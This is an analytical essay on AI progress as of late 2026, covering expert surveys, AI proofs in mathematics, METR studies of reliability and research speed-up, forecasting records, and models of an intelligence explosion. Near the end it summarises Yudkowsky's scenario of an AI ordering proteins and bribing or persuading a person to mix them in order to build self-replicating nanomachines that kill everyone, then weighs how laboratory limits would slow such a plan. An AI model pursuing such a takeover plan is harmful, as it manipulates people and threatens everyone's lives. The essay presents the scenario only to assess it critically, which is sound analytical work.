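### What surveys of researchers found

The AAAI report included a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder, about 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America. Van der Weij puts the share from companies at 19%. TechSpot reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. That may be 76% of fewer than 475 people, because participants chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31%, for example, answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

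Most of these researchers doubted a particular route to AGI and could still believe that AGI was possible. The report's own chapter on embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines that match or exceed human performance in the physical world. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses the researchers named included long-term planning, continuous learning and memory of particular events.

Researchers' forecasts for general AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would accomplish every task better or more cheaply than people. Their median estimate was a 50% chance by 2047, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports. When the survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the estimate was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the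 same ability.

A newer survey used a stricter definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. In April and May 2026 it defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The experts' figures together imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

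### Original mathematics

Doubts about mathematics are the easiest to judge, because a computer can check a proof. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), some participants thought this was unlikely. They argued that school olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, whereas the prize problems require new concepts that a "pattern matching paradigm" cannot supply. Several thought that AI would need an entirely new architecture. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

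In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and says it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Others took a week to adapt its main technique and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

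The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about how prime numbers are distributed. It states that a certain function equals zero only at points on a particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had failed to prove this, but had raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

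Three months later, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code. It is written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

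These results refute the claim that current AI cannot do original mathematics. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about AI working alone, since a mathematician chose the direction, but the unit distance result doesn't have that limitation. Some people then narrowed their doubts. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of predictions for the year, reports that several of them thought AI agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. But in August Claude wrote the paper on the zeros itself, although two mathematicians at Anthropic then prepared a more concise account for experts.

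LeCun's formula assumes that errors are permanent, much as Haroche and Raimond's estimate did for a quantum computer without error correction. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that nobody caught, the formula would put the chance that the whole proof was correct at about one in 24 million. But Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can try again.

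OpenAI's o3 model had already contradicted Chollet's doubt about new puzzles in December 2024, when it scored 76% on ARC within the contest's limit on computing and 88% with about 170 times as much. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but not that it was AGI, and he has since published harder puzzles. His doubt about efficiency still held after this result, because a system that needs so much more computing to gain another 12 points is not an efficient learner.

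### Reliability on long tasks

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check an answer immediately, which isn't possible in much other work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models for METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and its earlier results had shown that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. The new tests added much longer tasks, and some in which success depends on judgement.

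Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that rapid gains continued on tasks with checkable answers, but the models were weaker where judgement mattered. The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models work that its staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so high benchmark scores did not guarantee good work. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but they are more relevant to Marcus's complaint than any olympiad problem.

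METR's figures show that a success rate can sound good and still be far from reliable. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 3 hours and 6 minutes. If uncorrected errors occurred at a constant rate, as LeCun's formula assumes, the model would complete 56% of eight-hour tasks but only 6% of forty-hour ones. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. A model that catches its own mistakes would do better on long tasks than these estimates suggest.

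AI has caught up quickly at forecasting, which is one kind of judgement. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew this claim, partly because models could by then solve open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that sells AI forecasting, but tournament results support his revised view. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best AI systems. The professionals' lead had shrunk from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points, and the remaining lead could easily be due to chance. But forecasting questions eventually get a definite answer, so this success doesn't show that AI can choose a good research project.

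### Robots

Developers train many robots partly in simulation, where a robot can attempt a task very many times. But a simulation leaves out much of what makes robotics hard, and the AAAI report lists as an open question whether simulated agents are "doomed to succeed". When the report came out in 2025, nobody could yet build a robot that matched people across a broad range of tasks, although the report's chapter on embodied AI suggests that some or even most of the building blocks may already exist.

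Several companies have tried humanoid robots in factories, on narrow jobs such as moving parts. Even a robot that succeeds 96% of the time can be a nuisance there. If it handled one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and somebody would have to fix each failure.

Factory trials don't contradict Brooks, who allowed for demonstrations but doubted that general-purpose products would follow soon. The date he gave for dexterous robot hands that anyone can buy is still more than three years away.

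### Which doubts failed?

| Doubt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Text can't teach a model that an object moves with its table (LeCun) | Failed by early 2023, when chatbots could answer such questions |
| Errors pile up until long answers go wrong (LeCun) | Failed where a program can check each step |
| Language models can't solve unfamiliar puzzles (Chollet) | Failed on his first set of puzzles |
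| AI learns new tasks inefficiently (Chollet) | Held for o3; the proofs don't test it |
| Current AI can't do original mathematics (some LEAP participants) | Failed |
| AI is too unreliable for work without a quick check (Marcus) | Holds, on the evidence from METR and Epoch AI |
| AI will manage fewer than three of five listed tasks by 2029 (Marcus) | Open |
| No generally available dexterous robot hands before 2030 (Brooks) | Open |
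| Scaling current approaches is unlikely to lead to AGI (AAAI survey) | Too vague to score |

The doubts that respondents expressed in the AAAI survey are hard to score because the question set no date and people can disagree about what counts as a current approach. At the time of the survey, companies were only starting to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This method drove much of the later progress in mathematics and coding. A respondent could describe its wider use as scaling what already existed or as the new idea the doubters had asked for.

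Marcus's call for hybrids has the same weakness. A language model working with Lean combines a neural network with a strict system of symbols and rules, so he can reasonably claim it as an example. His critics can reply that the neural network found the proof and Lean only checked it. Marcus's list of five tasks is much more useful, since it has a date and names things people can try.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the split over AGI has more to do with people's views of technological history than with technical matters. Their argument fits the broadest doubts, such as LeCun's "off-ramp", which nobody can refute until someone builds AGI. It fits the narrower doubts less well, because experiments settled several of them within a few years.

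Most of the doubts that failed were about whether a model could do a certain thing at all, while those that still hold are about whether it can do it reliably, at a reasonable cost and outside a test. The evidence here doesn't settle whether models can keep learning on the job, an ability that AGI would probably need and that the AAAI panel named as one of the models' weaknesses.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

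In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters, and 38 of its questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
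| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. They were not independent, because the same improvement in language models helped with all of them, so the four surprises were closer to one large mistake.

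The specialists forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this may not have been because they knew more. On climate technology, the specialists were too optimistic by a wider margin than the superforecasters. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. If specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, their forecasts will be more accurate when it advances quickly than when it doesn't. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

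LEAP's forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems also proved too low. The median expert gave a 10% chance of success by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Riemann proof arrived 14 months after the survey closed. This alone wouldn't discredit the panel, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Some participants had also given low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, a reason unrelated to AI's abilities.

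*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. The rest were economists and policy researchers. These groups gave similar forecasts, as did superforecasters and the public, so being closer to the technology made little difference. The paper also notes that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

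The spring 2026 survey repeated the pattern. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on 3.4-hour tasks. Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts thought models would probably not reach eight hours until 2030, but if the four-month doubling continued, models would get there before the end of 2026.

Some forecasters did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters' predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but too low on AI companies' revenue growth. They were predicting only one year ahead, which is easier.

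### When the optimists were wrong

In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he promised more than a million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020. Neither happened, though other companies' driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Driverless cars fit this comparison, because even when the cars work, their makers have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

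Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton was an experimenter on neural networks but an outsider in radiology. He has since said that he meant only image analysis, and radiologists also do much other work, such as advising doctors and carrying out procedures.

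AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including Hinton's forecast and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" public predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate ordinary researchers are. Lists of mistaken sceptics also select people for having said something memorable.

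Hands-on experience doesn't always correct such optimism. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed it had made them 20% faster, as Dubach reports. They had plenty of practice but poor feedback, because nobody does the same task both with AI and without it.

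METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new ones. The ranges around these estimates, from 38% less time to 9% more and from 15% less to 9% more, both include a small slowdown. METR considers the results unreliable because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025.

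By November METR was trying a design that avoids this problem. Everyone does the same task with AI, but each person is randomly assigned a model. In the pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. People with the newer model were therefore about 1.8 times as fast on this task, but the result doesn't show how either group compares with people working without AI.

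## Could automated AI research speed itself up?

The task in METR's pilot, speeding up a program that trains models, is part of the work of building AI. If a new model helps its developers do such work faster, the next model arrives sooner and may help them even more. The dispute over takeoff is largely about whether this loop would speed up or slow down.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the argument in the mid-1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But the argument leaves out the size of each improvement. If every improvement were half as large as the one before, their total would never exceed twice the first.

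Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing numbers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture and install.

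The loop could be powerful because software is easy to copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

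### Returns to research effort

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Software then improves at a rate of:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

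Once AI does all the research, better software also means more labour, since the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of software quality is then:

growth rate ∝ A^(λ − β)

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research labour doubles. If r is 0.7, doubling research labour less than doubles software quality, which then increases labour by less than before, so progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If r is 1.4, doubling research labour more than doubles software quality, and progress speeds up.

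The table shows how much this matters when β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency.

| r | Fifth doubling takes | Ninth doubling takes | All nine take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 months | 24 months | 9 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 1.4 years |

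Chan and colleagues take their values of r from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This holds only if r stays that high and nothing else slows progress.

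These figures rest on limited data. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, so they left out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. The 90% ranges for r are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

Computing power also grew rapidly over the period Chan and colleagues studied, and they acknowledge that their estimates may attribute some of its effect to researchers. The λ value of 1.40 suggests that this happened. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If half the progress credited to researchers came from additional chips, all three central estimates of r would fall below 1.

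Other omissions could make the true r higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after an AI system's initial training, such as giving it better tools. The model also treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

Whatever r is today, the calculation can't hold for long. If each doubling kept taking 76% as long as the last, software would become infinitely good within two months of the tenfold mark. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

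### Chollet's objection

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion would not happen. He thought intelligence depends heavily on a mind's surroundings, so a better brain would not achieve much by itself. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which produces instruments and computers that help scientists do more science. In his view, science had advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists grew exponentially.

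Yudkowsky replied that human brains have achieved far more than chimpanzee brains in a similar natural environment, so brains clearly matter a great deal. That answers the first argument fairly well. The second argument is more serious because it is about r. Chan and colleagues agree that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

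But past science lacked part of this feedback loop. A discovery in chemistry may help chemists, but it doesn't produce more of them. Their numbers grew mainly because governments and companies trained and hired more people. If AI did the research, each discovery could enlarge the workforce directly. Chollet's observation is therefore evidence that ideas get harder to find, but not that the difficulty would grow faster than an automated workforce.

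### What the companies have measured

AI already does some research at the leading companies, which have begun to measure its effect. For the most detailed measurement, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

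The published part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

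Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding on trust.

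METR took no payment from Anthropic, and the result doesn't look like company hype. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor of two as plausible. Anthropic had a reason to be cautious, since progress at twice the old rate is a threshold in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

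OpenAI has mostly measured how well its agents do research tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the hardest kind of coding, on the software that runs finished models. These figures don't show how fast OpenAI's models are improving. In an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments.

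Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, although AI wrote most of its production code. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI helps scientists to design, train and debug new models, which could be very useful without changing the overall trend. Kavukcuoglu gave no figures, so the October measurement is the better evidence.

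Progress can keep accelerating only if each new model adds more to the speed of research than the last one did. A tool that doubled everyone's speed once would produce a faster but steady pace. So even solid evidence that AI had doubled the speed of research at Anthropic would not prove that automated research keeps speeding itself up.

### Computing power for experiments

The doubt with the most evidence behind it is that the supply of chips could limit any speedup. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. An AI company can copy its AI researchers but not its data centres, and chips running those researchers can't be used for experiments.

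Whitfill and Wu (2025) found, from limited data, that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion if the computing power experiments need grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a useful experiment has to be 1% of the size of the largest run. If researchers double the efficiency of training, a company can build a model that would previously have needed twice the computing power, but a useful experiment now also has to be one that would previously have needed twice as much. The same chips can still run only the same number of useful experiments, however many researchers the company has.

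No one knows whether experiments must grow in this way. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones, so researchers could have undervalued it after a small experiment. But developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and more research could improve those predictions.

The speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence against the strongest version of this doubt. Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, has heard economists claim that a shortage of computing power would prevent even a doubling. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a doubling driven mainly by extra labour rules out that view. It doesn't rule out a shortage that appears later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

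In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't work on its report, calculates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. That progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If the two had contributed equally and training runs kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She also assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in improving algorithms. With the number of chips fixed, progress then rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Because the easy ideas would also run out sooner, she settles on about ten times.

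Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is only weak support for the estimate because it is self-reported. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that calibrated answers are hard to get. The software developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower.

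Cotra's assumption also conflicts with the figures behind the 1.5-year estimate. In her model, doubling the researchers makes algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast, compared with 2.6 times in Chan and colleagues' calculation. With the same r but Cotra's weaker response to labour, a tenfold acceleration would take about 3.7 years. So even if r is above 1, a company's ability to substitute researchers for chips affects the speed of takeoff.

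### Training runs and tasks that resist automation

The largest training runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality would eventually double every two weeks, so most improvements would have to arrive without a new run of that length. Developers can already improve a finished model with further training. More efficient training also helps, but a company has to choose between training an equally good model in less time and training a better model in the same time. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much delays from training runs would matter.

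Work that AI can't do could impose a stricter limit. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their present speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. If AI did 50%, research would go at most twice as fast. These limits are less rigid in practice, because researchers can switch to projects that need less of the slow work.

The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which the share of research and development that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also cite a mathematical analysis by Davidson and others showing that fast enough automation could in principle produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. But that analysis covers automated research on hardware as well as software, and nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest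 to automate.

### Research judgement

Choosing what to work on may be one of those tasks. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the views of 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Fifteen distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought the main difficulty was recognising a good idea, since a model can easily produce thousands of ideas. A doctoral student argued that a few research ideas matter enormously and most hardly matter, whereas models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell the exceptional ideas from the rest.

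The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. One automated system came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, although at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. But models failed to design useful new tests for METR. METR also reported that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers there described "signs of life".

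Predicting the result of a proposed experiment is also easier to practise than choosing a direction for a year's work. The model can learn from thousands of small experiments with known results, but it gets little feedback on whether a research programme was worthwhile. Kahneman and Klein found the same difference between tasks in which people can and can't acquire reliable intuition.

### Company researchers and academics

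In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. But only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

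Those proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. People who find the subject important were probably more likely to accept, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations or professional contacts. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' answers for the main comparisons. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the proportions.

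Company researchers see new models before anyone else does, and a former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember earlier objections that "just turned out to be false". Their experience is relevant, but they also benefit if investors expect rapid progress. Some participants added that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, so the researchers may have been optimistic before they saw any private evidence.

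Academics face different pressures from company researchers. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If academics would express doubt whether or not automated AI research was going to speed itself up, their doubt is very weak evidence that it won't. Company researchers' confidence is equally weak evidence if they would express it either way.

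Views that go against these pressures are more informative. One professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. A company researcher thought data might limit how far self-improvement could go, and another expected change to be gradual. The worry about data is reasonable, because text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, but this is harder in fields such as biology.

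Later events have supported the company researchers' view of the first half of the loop. A doctoral student doubted in 2025 that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, and within a year one had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Even some specialists who take the loop seriously expected a slower start. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. But these results mainly show that AI is becoming a good researcher, and are much weaker evidence about whether research by AI will keep accelerating when the supply of chips doesn't.

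### The measurement that would decide

The doubt about computing power comes closest to meeting the conditions for trusting an experimenter's doubt. It concerns a step that the argument needs, and it applies to every route that depends on large experiments. But nobody has measured the obstacle well enough to say whether better methods would remove it, and no company has tried research with millions of automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips. The doubt is a good reason to distrust the 1.5-year figure, but not to rule out acceleration.

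The other doubts are weaker. Training runs are slow, but developers have ways to improve a model between them. The doubt that some tasks resist automation is too general until someone identifies the tasks. The doubt about research judgement is specific and people have tested it, but the tests show the limits of present models, and those limits have been changing quickly.

The most useful measurement would be how much faster algorithms improve when a company adds AI researchers without adding computing power for experiments. A company could give similar teams the same AI agents but different amounts of computing power, and check whether each team's improvements still worked in the largest training runs. If teams with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many lasting improvements, the main obstacle to an intelligence explosion would be much smaller than the doubters think. If those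 teams' agents spent most of their time waiting for experiments, or their improvements failed in the largest runs, extra AI researchers would soon stop helping.

AI companies may already have some of the evidence on whether automated AI research could speed itself up. Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI developers to report how they divide their spending between human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the company did not allow it to publish them.

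## Would laboratory work slow a far more capable AI?

If AI research does speed itself up, the immediate result is better software. Forecasts of a fast takeoff often add that very capable AI would soon produce physical technologies far beyond anything people can make now. The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, meaning manufacture by machines like Drexler's assemblers. Someone can accept the claim about software and still doubt the one about physical technologies, because physical machines have to be built and tested.

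Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin*, an essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, describes one way it might do so. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny factory. The factory builds tougher machines, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky relies on earlier analysis of the least that nanotechnology could achieve, which is a level-one argument like Drexler's. Like Drexler, he gives no steps between the proteins and the tougher machines.

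In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies much faster than people could. She thinks that a year or two into this process, they will probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. She doesn't explain how they would do it. This is a level-four claim, so it needs the most support.

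### What titotal found

In September 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, published *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, for which Moriarty answered questions about the experiments. Freitas and Merkle's collaboration had planned to complete three of its four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. But nearly everyone in it worked on theory, and Moriarty's was the only experimental team.

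Ideally, an AI would replace experiments with simulations, but accurate simulations of chemical reactions take a lot of computing time. Nobody can solve the exact quantum equations for more than a few particles, so chemists use approximations. With the most common method, computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so simulating a system twice as large takes about 8 times as long. With a more accurate standard method, it grows as about the seventh power, and the larger system takes about 128 times as long. According to titotal, high-quality simulations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer.

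Approximations that need less computation can disagree about whether a step works at all. The collaboration simulated a germanium tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but pulling it off again took less energy than leaving it there, and the tool failed in four runs out of five. A later paper reported that the tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulated success rates, 20% and 100%, were so far apart that someone had to test the tool in a laboratory.

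The experiments ran into difficulties that were not in the calculations. Moriarty's group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. On silicon, he explained, experimenters can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the surface, where it picks up silicon atoms. Diamond is too hard for this, so they had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. A theorist comparing the two materials' strength would have had little reason to think of this.

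titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the 2023 pace, if anyone could build them at all. AI would speed up the work, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. A robotic laboratory could do much of this, but somebody would have to build it first, without nanotechnology.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, titotal's 60 years would shrink to six. Cotra's one or two years would require progress 30 to 60 times as fast as in 2023. If a quarter of the 60 years were laboratory work that nobody could speed up, that work would still take 15 years, however fast the AI thought.

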